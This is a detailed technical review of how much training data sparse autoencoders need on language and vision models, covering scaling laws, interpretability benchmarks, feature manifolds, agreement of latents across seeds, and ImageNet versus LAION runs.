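The 1.28 billion presentations have about the same effect as 603 million fresh activations. The predicted explained variance is $0.760 - 0.061 - 0.021 = 0.678$. The measured value must lie between 0.676 and 0.681, since the score at 40 million was within 0.005 of the best in its series. The formula takes latents in thousands and activations in millions. Entering the full counts instead would give 0.758, which is higher than any of the 96 runs.

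The law predicts a score of 0.685 for 1.28 billion fresh activations, while the best measured score was 0.681. It therefore slightly overestimates the benefit of new data here, and following it would mean using a set of 80 million activations rather than 40 million. Koriagin and colleagues tested twelve combinations of width and training length. In half of them, they found the same kind of error, with the law giving a set one size larger than the measurements did, and in the other half the two agreed.

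The law fits very well at the low end. For 16,000 latents and one million unique activations, it predicts that 128 million presentations are equivalent to about 25 million fresh ones and give an explained variance of 0.580, which matches the measured value. The predicted limit for that set is also about 25 million fresh presentations, so even unlimited further training would hardly help.

Wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition, according to the fitted $R^*$, which falls from about 24 for 16,000 latents to about 8 for 128,000. One possible reason is that a wider SAE has more latents for rare patterns, and a small set of activations contains few or no examples of them.

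The law's typical error on the 96 runs is 0.0048. To test it on unseen runs, Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to the shortest and longest runs and predicted the 640-million-presentation runs with a typical error of 0.0031. They also left out the widest dictionary and predicted its scores from the narrower ones. This worked for the longest runs but less well for shorter ones, in which the widest SAE had not finished training. They did not train on images, so using these constants for a vision model would be a guess.

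### Other models and other kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the experiment at a width of 32,000 on an early and a late layer of Llama, and on three sizes of another language model, Qwen3. Explained variance levelled off in each case, although the best scores ranged from 0.681 in the middle layer of Llama to 0.796 in the smallest Qwen model. The law fitted all of these results to within 0.0009 when the shape of the curve was fixed and its height was adjusted for each model and layer. These runs all used one width, so they don't test whether the amount of data needed grows with dictionary width in the same way in these other layers and models.

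They also compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, again with 32,000 latents, and all three levelled off at 40 million unique activations. The JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents instead of 32, so the threshold may not depend strongly on sparsity. However, this comparison changed the type of SAE as well as the sparsity, and the main experiment kept sparsity fixed.

The runs on mathematics and Python code bear on LawrenceC's question about datasets. Code needed 40 million unique activations, the same as general web text at that width and training length, although under the dataset explanation it should have leveled off well before web text. Mathematics needed 80 million, but its difference from code is slight, since it missed the cutoff at 40 million by only 0.0015.

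Narrowing the topic didn't lower the threshold in this experiment, but the dataset explanation for images could still be right. Python files may cover one subject, but they probably don't repeat their contents as often as ImageNet repeats border terriers. An SAE with 32,000 latents can also keep dividing code into finer patterns once it has learned the broad ones, so a narrow subject doesn't necessarily mean few features.

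### When the latents become readable

Reconstruction and interpretability need not level off at the same point. Koriagin and colleagues ran tests from *SAEBench* on 24 of their SAEs, all with 640 million presentations. For each test, they found the smallest set of unique activations whose score was close to the best in its series:

| Measure | 16,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
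| Explained variance | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Squared reconstruction error | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Automated interpretability | 40 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Feature absorption | 80 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Sparse probing | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |

Automated interpretability needs twice as much data as squared error at the two larger widths and half as much at the smallest. It needs two to four times as much as explained variance, but those two rows define "close" differently. For explained variance, "close" means within 0.005 of the best score. For the other measures, it means within 5% of the range between the best and worst scores. On a fixed test set, squared error is explained variance on another scale, so the definition alone explains why, at 16,000 latents, the threshold is 80 million for squared error and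 20 million for explained variance.

Even that difference may be noise. Chanin considers a difference of 0.016 reliable, but 5% of the range of scores in a series is smaller than that unless the scores vary by more than 0.32. Koriagin and colleagues describe the changes beyond the recommended set size as modest. They also trained each SAE only once, so they could not estimate how much the thresholds vary with the random seed.

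Automated interpretability scores remained high across the whole series, down to five million unique activations. Readable latents in a language model evidently don't require hundreds of millions of different activations. But Heap and colleagues showed that a high score can come from latents for single words, so this result doesn't establish that five million activations are enough for abstract features.

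Sparse probing performance hardly changed with the amount of data. In the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, feature absorption got worse as the number of unique activations increased. This fits the view that absorption comes from the training objective rather than a lack of examples. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between the latents of separately trained SAEs keeps improving after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving.

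### Features that take up many latents

A rule stated in activations per latent is most useful if each latent represents a separate feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how this can fail. A feature manifold is a continuous family of related features. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, for example. An SAE could cover that circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each represent a short stretch of the day.

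Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. Each latent then covered a shorter arc and was active less often. An SAE trained on a real model might keep using more latents to represent a common circular feature and never learn the rarer features.

Their mathematical model treats this as a choice about where to spend latents. If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and receives $m_i$ latents, the total loss is

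$$\sum_i p_i L_i(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i = n$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present. An ordinary, separate feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features are like this, the best choice is one latent for each of the $n$ most common features, and a wider dictionary finds rarer ones. For a manifold, the loss may instead fall slowly, as $m^{-\beta}$, so there is always something to gain from another latent.

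Suppose the most common feature is a manifold, all others are discrete, and the $i$-th most common feature is $i^{-1.5}$ times as frequent as the first. With $m$ latents already on the manifold, another lowers the loss by about $\beta m^{-\beta-1}$, while a latent for the $i$-th feature lowers it by $i^{-1.5}$, both in units of the first feature's frequency. With $\beta = 0.05$ and about 100 million latents on the manifold, the two gains are equal at roughly the 2.9-millionth feature, and rarer features get no latent. This agrees with a simulation by Michaud and colleagues in which an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

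More generally, they let frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and gave every feature the same slowly falling loss. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $n$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the number of latents would increase the number of features found by only about 62%.

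It is not known whether real SAEs behave this way. In further toy experiments, the loss fell slowly on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on some of these spheres. When the distance also varied, as it would for a feature that can be weaker or stronger, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm.

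Their attempt to estimate $\alpha$ from real SAEs is less convincing. In two SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, the frequencies of the latents fell with rank as $i^{-0.57}$ and $i^{-0.74}$. They took this to mean that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and favour the harmless case. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features, especially if several latents share a manifold.

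The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found doesn't show which case applies either. In the mathematical model, the frequency of the rarest learned feature falls as $n^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and as $n^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the harmful one. A threshold near $1/n$ fits either case if the corresponding $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is close to zero.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as many latents on one manifold should. In SAEs for Gemma 2, few latents had a near-duplicate, and in the one SAE where they checked the closest pairs, one latent of each pair was dead. In an SAE with 7,680 latents for Inception-v1, an older image network, a substantial share of the latents had a very similar neighbour. These may just be duplicates, which the sparsity penalty does little to discourage. But if vision SAEs do use more latents for continuous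 families, such as edges at different angles, then with the same number of activations per latent they would get more activations per separate concept than text SAEs.

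## How much data it takes to find the same features again

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much data text SAEs need to score well on standard tests, and how much they need to find the same latents again. They used three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four types of SAE (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million.

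The smaller sets contain a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of text. The 5 million activations therefore came from about as many documents as the 500 million. That favours the small sets, because coverage of rare subjects depends heavily on the number of documents. The equivalent for images would be to keep a few patches from every image, which is very different from using fewer images.

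It is unclear how long Ghosh and colleagues trained their autoencoders. They write that they fixed the number of optimization steps, but also that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These can't both be true, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If they used each activation once, the runs with less data also had far fewer training steps, and the 5-million runs would have ended before the sparsity penalty reached full strength at step 5,000.

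### Scores that change little with more data

The table shows how much better the 500-million SAEs for Gemma scored than the smaller ones, averaged over matched settings. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| 500 million compared with: | ReLU, 5 million | ReLU, 50 million | BatchTopK, 5 million | BatchTopK, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.002* | +0.007* | +0.002 |
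| Automated interpretability | +0.020* | +0.006 | +0.032* | +0.003 |
| One-latent probing | +0.018* | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098* | −0.030* | −0.032 | −0.055 |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million, although loss recovered is a lenient measure. Interpretability did not rise steadily in every SAE. In one BatchTopK SAE for Qwen, the score went from 0.854 at 5 million to 0.869, 0.854 and then 0.838 at 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't consistently make latents easier to describe. Their averages for Gemma are higher at 500 million than at 5 million, but the gain is small for a hundred times as much data.

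Absorption got worse with more data in the ReLU SAEs. Spurious correlation removal fell in the same Qwen SAE, from 0.273 at 5 million to −0.012 at 500 million. Chanin had warned that this score can fall as training gets longer, so the drop is weak evidence that the SAE trained on less data was better.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether choosing more varied activations could make up for having fewer of them. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen and so avoids near-duplicates. This method also favours unusually large activations. In Gemma, the 5 million it selected were on average 29% larger than those in the full stream, while a random 5 million matched the stream's average.

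Random selection gave better reconstruction than farthest-point sampling. Dropping near-duplicates from a small text set evidently doesn't improve reconstruction, probably because common activations account for much of the error. Farthest-point sampling did, however, give higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons.

Some of that gain may come from greater sparsity. In a BatchTopK SAE for Qwen trained on 5 million activations, the diverse set raised the interpretability score from 0.852 to 0.878 but also lowered the average number of active latents (L0) from 86 to 63. Sparser SAEs can score higher even when the data is the same. In the ReLU SAEs for Gemma, a stronger sparsity penalty cut L0 from 1,290 to 914 and raised the score from 0.712 to 0.734.

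### How to match the latents of two SAEs

Ghosh and colleagues paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, as Paulo and Belrose had done. Here is an invented example of the cosine similarities between the decoder directions of two SAEs with three latents each:

| | Reference latent X | Reference latent Y | Reference latent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Latent B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
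| Latent C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A and B are both closest to X, but X can have only one partner. Pairing A with X, B with Y and C with Z gives a total similarity of 1.45. Pairing A with Y, B with X and C with Z gives 2.00, the highest possible, so the algorithm returns this pairing. C and Z are paired although they have little in common, because every latent must have a partner.

If the encoder directions give a latent the same partner, Ghosh and colleagues call that partner its counterpart. A strict match is a counterpart that also passes Paulo and Belrose's cutoff of 0.7. C and Z could easily be counterparts but would never be a strict match.

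In two of the Gemma examples, the paired latents responded to different things. In one pair, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent in the 5-million SAE responded to medical words, especially about cancer and research, while its counterpart in the 500-million SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In another pair, with a similarity below 0.2, one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting. Only the pair with a similarity above 0.8 clearly had the same meaning, with both latents responding to comparative words such as those before "than".

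A cosine similarity of 0.5 is far higher than two random directions would have in a space this large. But it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and only a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the two directions could still have different meanings.

For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, 67% of latents had a counterpart at 5 million activations and 83% at 50 million. Strict matches were much rarer:

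| Strict matches with the 500-million SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The percentages in all six rows were still rising at 50 million, so the table can't show how much data would be enough. They also depend on the cutoff: at 50 million, 18% of the latents in Qwen's BatchTopK SAE matched at a cutoff of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

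The pairs may also agree for a reason unrelated to data. In two of the three published examples, the matched latents had the same position in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the SAEs had started from different random weights, the chance of each such match would be about one in 16,000 or less, so they probably started from the same weights. Two latents could then match because both still resemble their common starting point, even after they have come to mean different things. The 2782 pair, the one with a similarity below 0.2, fits that explanation. SAEs that start from different weights might agree less than the table suggests.

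Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The DeepMind team told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed, and they suspected that this helped another group match latents between layers.

### When more data should lead to the same latents

Ghosh and colleagues proved a theorem about when a sample and the full dataset should produce the same latents. They measure the distance between the decoder directions of two SAEs, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, as

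$$d_D(\theta,\theta') = \min_P \lVert \bar{D}(\theta) - \bar{D}(\theta')P \rVert_F$$

The columns of $\bar{D}$ are the decoder directions scaled to length one, $P$ puts them in a different order, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is zero if the two SAEs have the same directions in any order. The encoder distance works the same way. For a full set of $N$ activations and a random fraction $q$ of it, the theorem states that both distances approach zero as $N$ grows, provided that four assumptions hold:

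1. Both SAEs have the same design and objective, and both datasets give the same weight to each kind of activation.
2. As the samples grow, the average loss on each one approaches the average over all possible activations, for every setting of the weights at once.
3. Training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every SAE with the lowest possible loss over all activations has the same latents, apart from their order, and an SAE with clearly different latents has a clearly higher loss.

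The proof follows almost directly from these assumptions. The second and third imply that both SAEs approach the lowest possible loss over all activations. Under the fourth, only one set of latents achieves that loss, so both SAEs approach the same set.

Assumptions 1 and 2 are reasonable for random samples, but farthest-point sampling breaks assumption 1 because it favours large activations. Assumption 3 is doubtful because training can settle in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss but a very different SAE would have a lower loss. Paulo and Belrose blame these local optima for the disagreement between their SAEs. Assumption 4 fails if a model represents something in a way that several sets of latents can describe equally well.

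Experiments with random seeds test these two doubtful assumptions together. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed have the same objective and train on identical activations, so the argument implies that they should learn the same features given enough data. In practice, their features still differ after billions of tokens.

Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem would not show whether 5 million activations are enough. It describes the limit as the dataset grows without bound, so that any fixed fraction of it does too, and it gives no rate of convergence.

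Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem that does include an amount of data. It applies to dictionaries for which no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries with $n$ latents each perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

activations, they must be the same apart from order and scale. For a toy problem with 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is 940,800 activations. With 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, the number has more than 400 digits.

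The theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient, but much less may be enough. In the toy problem, TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 data points reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much data a real SAE needs.

On real language-model activations, Song and colleagues found an average matched similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs with different seeds. An average can be high even when many features match poorly, so this result doesn't necessarily show better agreement than the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. For example, if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40, the average would also be about 0.80.

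### Disagreement that more data does not remove

Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M's activations over 8 billion tokens. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no strict match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while a wider dictionary or more active latents reduced it.

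The most detailed study of random seeds is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and trained on one billion tokens. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. In a separate test that varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

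As a group, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space, and the main directions of that part were much the same from one SAE to another, so the latents weren't random. Different SAEs can find the same subspace but represent it with different directions. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found that plane, but a latent for one of those features reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time. The other 80 features nearly always reappeared.

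If this is also common in Gemma, some of the unmatched latents in Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs represent the same information along different axes, and more data would not necessarily make two SAEs learn the same axes. The synthetic test doesn't prove that all unstable latents arise this way. In GPT-2, unstable latents were also rarer than stable ones, and removing them did little damage to reconstruction, so for some purposes they may not be worth the extra data.

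The design of the SAE also affects how reproducible its latents are. On GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64. However, the ReLU SAE had worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. In *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), a constraint that ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction made separately trained dictionaries more similar. Those SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, with or without the constraint. The amount of data needed for reproducible latents therefore depends partly on the training method.

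### The limits of a 500-million reference

Training an SAE again with a different seed can produce different features, even with 500 million training activations. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with different seeds on each of several language models. After 500 million tokens, 56% of the latents in an SAE for Pythia-410M had a match in both of the others, as did 57% for GPT-2. These SAEs each had 64 active latents.

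Lim and colleagues also tracked SAEs for Pythia-70M as training went from 50 million to one billion tokens. Among latents that matched in both of the two other seeds or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% to 76%. The result depended heavily on sparsity. With 256 active latents, only 3% of all latents matched in both other seeds after a billion tokens, partly because 69% of the dictionary was dead.

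With 50 million activations, Gemma's BatchTopK SAE matched 28.9% of the reference. That would be about half of the possible matches if a second SAE trained on 500 million activations could match only 57%. However, 57% is not the actual limit for Gemma, because Lim and colleagues studied other models and compared only decoder directions. A shared starting point in Ghosh and colleagues' runs could also raise the limit. To measure it, Ghosh and colleagues needed a second Gemma SAE trained on 500 million activations from a different seed. Without one, an unmatched latent could be due to either too little data or the random start.

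The reference is still useful for measuring a trend because it stays the same. The increase in matches shows that SAEs trained on more activations became more like it. But some latents in the reference may be accidents of its own training, so the matches don't show that 71% of Gemma's real features were missing at 50 million activations.

### Agreement between vision SAEs

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained ReLU SAEs on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using only 4,000 photographs. SigLIP learns from images and captions, much as CLIP does. For DINOv2, the photographs gave about one million activations. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations each, or 82 million in total, so each DINOv2 activation was used about 80 times.

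Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, then compared a sample of latents from each SAE with their partners in the other four. He also tested whether partners had the same effect on the model's output by removing one latent's contribution, then its partner's, and recording how the output changed each time. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

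| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs above 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that passed the output test | 12% | 41% | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the test is hard to pass by chance. It was also stricter than comparing directions alone. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with a direction similarity above 0.7 failed it.

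The 79% for layer 11 of DINOv2 and the 2.2% for Gemma at 5 million activations measure different things. Li compared SAEs trained on identical data, while Ghosh and colleagues compared a small run with a much larger one. Li also used a ReLU SAE less than a fifth as wide as the narrowest in the text study. The sparse ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 were about as stable as Li's, with more than five times as many latents. They used a billion tokens, but nobody checked whether a million, repeated 80 times, would have done as well. Within vision, agreement ranged from 20% to 79% with the same 4,000 photographs, so the layer, width and sparsity clearly matter a lot.

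Much larger image datasets don't guarantee agreement either. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on all of ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs. For DINOv2, this was about 250 million patch activations, or 12.5 billion presentations over the 50 epochs. The average matched similarity between SAEs with different seeds was still only 0.54 for TopK SAEs, while it was 0.71 for ReLU SAEs.

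Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs as a remedy. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters, then required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with positive weights that add up to one. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average. This raised the similarity to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced most of this improvement to the starting point. The archetypal SAEs all began with the same cluster centres as their decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training started. Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same start and measured the distance between runs, which is one minus the average matched similarity:

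| Distance between two runs | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAEs agreed more closely than the archetypal ones when they had the same start. In a separate test on Pythia with random starts, two ordinary SAEs also grew similar faster than two archetypal ones. After 50 million tokens, the distance to the nearest latent in the other SAE averaged about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. The vision test used only pictures of rabbits, so it can't rule out that the archetypal method helps on a broader set of images.

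With random starts, the text SAEs in the table agreed more closely than the vision SAEs, the opposite of what one might expect from Li's 79%. This isn't a fair test of the two modalities, because the text came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles and the images came from a single class.

### What this means for the amount of image data

None of these vision experiments varies the amount of data enough to show how many images an SAE needs. Li used 4,000 photographs throughout. Fel and colleagues changed 5% or 10% of their dataset and saw similar instability, but this tests only small changes to the data. There is no vision counterpart to the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% in Gemma.

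Agreement between seeds also can't show that 4,000 images contain enough concepts. If a concept appears in one photograph in 10,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 4,000 contains it. Every SAE trained on them would then lack the concept, which would not reduce their agreement. A better test would compare SAEs trained on different sets of 4,000 images with each other and with one trained on a much larger collection.

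The text results weaken the claim that vision SAEs need hundreds of times less data. The evidence for Fry's SAE was that it had readable latents after a single training run, and he did not check whether a second run would find the same ones. On the usual interpretability score, text SAEs trained on 5 million activations came within about 0.03 of those trained on 500 million. Five million is about four times Fry's 1.28 million activations, and the true gap could be smaller because Ghosh and colleagues did not test fewer than 5 million. Text SAEs may still need more data to find abstract features like Fry's latent for France, which this score doesn't measure separately.

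## From ImageNet to varied web images

One explanation for the small amount of image data is that ImageNet is an easy dataset. Its creators built ImageNet-1k for a classification contest, so they chose 1,000 classes in advance and collected a similar number of photographs for each. The training set has 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. The subjects are unevenly distributed. Dogs account for 118 classes, so roughly one image in eight is labelled as some kind of dog, and primates account for another 18.

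Ordinary text has nothing like this balance. A few words turn up constantly and most turn up very rarely.

### How often a class or a word appears

Zipf's law is a rough description of word frequencies. It states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of $V$ words, the word of rank $r$ makes up a fraction

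$$p(r) = \frac{1}{r\,H_V}, \qquad H_V = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{V} \approx \ln V + 0.577$$

of all the words in the text. With a vocabulary of a million words, $H_V$ is about 14.4, and the word of rank 10,000 appears about 7 times per million words. An average ImageNet class appears 1,000 times per million images.

The coverage formula, $e^{-pU}$, then gives the amount of data needed for a 95% chance of at least one example. The last column gives the amount that contains 100 examples on average.

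| | Per million | 95% chance of one example | 100 examples on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog of any breed | 118,000 | 25 images | 850 images |
| Average ImageNet class | 1,000 | 3,000 images | 100,000 images |
| Smallest ImageNet class | 571 | 5,200 images | 175,000 images |
| Word of rank 10,000 | 7 | 431,000 words | 14.4 million words |

The word needs 144 times as much data as the average class. By the same formula, an ImageNet class is about as common as the 70th most common word in English, something like "could" or "other". A word would have to rank near 70,000 to be rarer than a class by the factor of a thousand that surprised Arthur in Fry's results.

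However, this arithmetic uses classes and words, while an SAE learns features. A photograph labelled "border terrier" may also contain grass, a lead, a child's hand and a blurred background, and any of these could have its own latent. Text features don't correspond to single words either. A latent for legal citations activates on many different names and numbers, so it can activate far more often than any one of them appears. The rank of 10,000 is also arbitrary, and a different rank would give a different ratio.

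A more specific problem with using ImageNet's balance to explain Fry's results is that France and the 1950s are not ImageNet classes, so nobody ensured that the dataset had a thousand pictures of each. The latents that impressed people most represent concepts that ImageNet contains by accident, and nobody has counted how often those concepts appear.

Even a thousand images of a class don't guarantee that an SAE will learn a separate latent for it. ImageNet's training set has about 150,000 pictures of dogs, more than a thousand per breed. Yet Fry found that the top images for his dog latents tended to include several breeds, and that these latents mixed classes more than latents for other subjects did. CLIP may represent the breeds too similarly for an SAE to separate them, or the sparsity penalty may favour one broad dog latent.

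### Two runs with different images

In 2024, Gytis Daujotas trained one SAE on ImageNet and one on images from LAION, the kind of varied web collection that Fry had hoped to use. Both SAEs used CLIP's final image embedding, so each image gave one activation.

Daujotas described the ImageNet run in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024) and published the LAION run in a follow-up a few months later.

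| | ImageNet run | LAION run |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.4 million | 5 million |
| Latents | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Live latents | about 58,000 (35%) | 60,620 (74%) |
| Average active latents (L0) | not reported | about 60 |
| Explained variance | 88% | 65% |

The ImageNet run included a better test of whether latents were interpretable than Fry's hand-picked examples. Daujotas added each latent's direction to the embedding of a template picture, and the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 drew the result. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen pictures clearly showed the intended change. Google's Gemini also wrote a label for each latent, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great explanations.

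These are high scores for an SAE trained on only 1.4 million activations. But the pictures used 7.5 times the largest activation found in the data, so they show how a direction affects the generator at an extreme strength. A latent could pass this test and still activate on a confusing mixture of real photographs. The labels are closer to the usual test of readability, and more than a third of them fell short of "good".

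Explained variance dropped from 88% to 65% in the LAION run. Daujotas thought this was probably because the LAION images were more varied and harder to compress. We would expect this drop if the dataset explanation were right, but the runs differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

The LAION run had half as many latents, which tends to lower explained variance. He also chose its settings by looking at sample latents from several SAEs, because he knew of no good measure of interpretability. An SAE picked for readable latents may be sparser than one picked for reconstruction, and he noted that sparser SAEs had more generic latents and higher reconstruction error. The follow-up also lists a different CLIP model, but its embeddings have the same 1,280 dimensions, so it's unclear whether the model changed.

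The missing L0 matters most, as two commenters on the first post noticed. Without it, 88% and 65% can't be compared.

The two SAEs ended up with almost the same number of live latents, about 58,000 and 61,000. This is more surprising, because if ImageNet had no new concepts left to learn, training on 3.6 times as many images, and more varied ones, should have produced many more live latents. The LAION SAE had only 81,920 latents in total, which may have limited how many were live. But the larger dataset also gave each latent more chances to activate, and a latent counted as live if it activated even once.

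Daujotas took the 105,000 dead latents in the first run as a sign that the SAE was undertrained for the number of images it had. Fry had attributed the redundancy in his own dictionary to the images. The training method, rather than the images, may also explain Daujotas's dead latents. He did not revive dead latents during training, and without such precautions most of a dictionary can die. A commenter suggested a remedy from Gao and colleagues, starting each latent's encoder and decoder with the same direction.

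A cleaner comparison would train one SAE on ImageNet images and another on the same number of LAION images, with the same CLIP model, width and L0, and then test each on both datasets. This would show whether an SAE scores worse because it has learned less or because its test images are harder.

### An L0 larger than the number of live latents

*Prisma* later reported an L0 of 122,631 for one of Daujotas's SAEs. This must be the ImageNet SAE, because the LAION one has only 81,920 latents. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Daujotas's finding that only 58,000 of the SAE's latents ever activated on his images, since the average number active per image can't exceed the number that activate across all images.

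Both numbers can be correct only if the two tests fed the SAE different activations. At least 64,000 latents that stayed silent on all 1.4 million of his images would have to be active on a typical image in the later test. A different selection of photographs is very unlikely to cause that, but a difference in how the two tests prepared the embeddings could, because an SAE's latents depend on the size and offset of its input as well as its direction. For example, if only one test rescaled the embeddings to length one, tens of thousands of latents could be silent in one test and active in the other.

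That is a guess, which the published figures neither confirm nor rule out. Daujotas wrote in his follow-up that SAEs on CLIP can find "hundreds of active features" in an image, which suggests that he didn't usually see more than 100,000 of them. If the higher figure applied to his own test, the 88% would mean little, because the SAE would be using nearly a hundred latents for each of the embedding's 1,280 dimensions.

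### Why an autoencoder can lower the model's loss

In Fry's experiment, CLIP's loss on ImageNet fell when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, although an imperfect reconstruction should make the model's output worse. The loss was already below the original after the SAE had trained on 40,000 images. If the SAE improves the model by leaving out information that isn't useful on ImageNet, it has learned only part of what CLIP represents, which would help explain why so little data was enough.

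LawrenceC's proposed explanation is that many of the features CLIP learned from its much broader training data do not help on ImageNet. On this account, an SAE trained on ImageNet reconstructs the directions in which ImageNet's images vary and discards the rest, which would be useful on other images but hurt performance on ImageNet.

Fry agreed and added his own explanation, based on the dogs and primates. CLIP represents similar breeds with very similar activations. The SAE's errors push those activations apart a little at random, which he thought would lower the loss on average. This seems less convincing, because a random push is as likely to move a border terrier towards the wrong breed as away from it.

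Joseph and colleagues saw the loss fall in some of their own SAEs and suggested that the SAE removes noise. This is easiest to see when few latents are active. Suppose the useful part of an activation lies along 26 directions and the noise is spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions. A reconstruction along only those 26 directions keeps the useful part and about 2.5% of the noise. A real SAE would keep somewhat more, since noise affects which latents it selects. The argument is weaker for the many *Prisma* SAEs with a very high L0.

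A trained network always gives the same activation for the same image, so "noise" here would have to mean either interference between overlapping features or details of the image that don't help with the task.

The effect also appears in DINO, and the original DINO learned from ImageNet, so its activations can't contain features left over from a larger collection of web images. LawrenceC's explanation therefore can't fully account for the effect, but a broader version of it is still possible. DINO learned without labels, so it presumably represents many things about a photograph that don't help to name the object in it, such as the lighting or the object's position. An SAE could lower the loss by dropping some of those. This broader explanation differs little from the denoising one, since in both the SAE removes variation that the task doesn't need.

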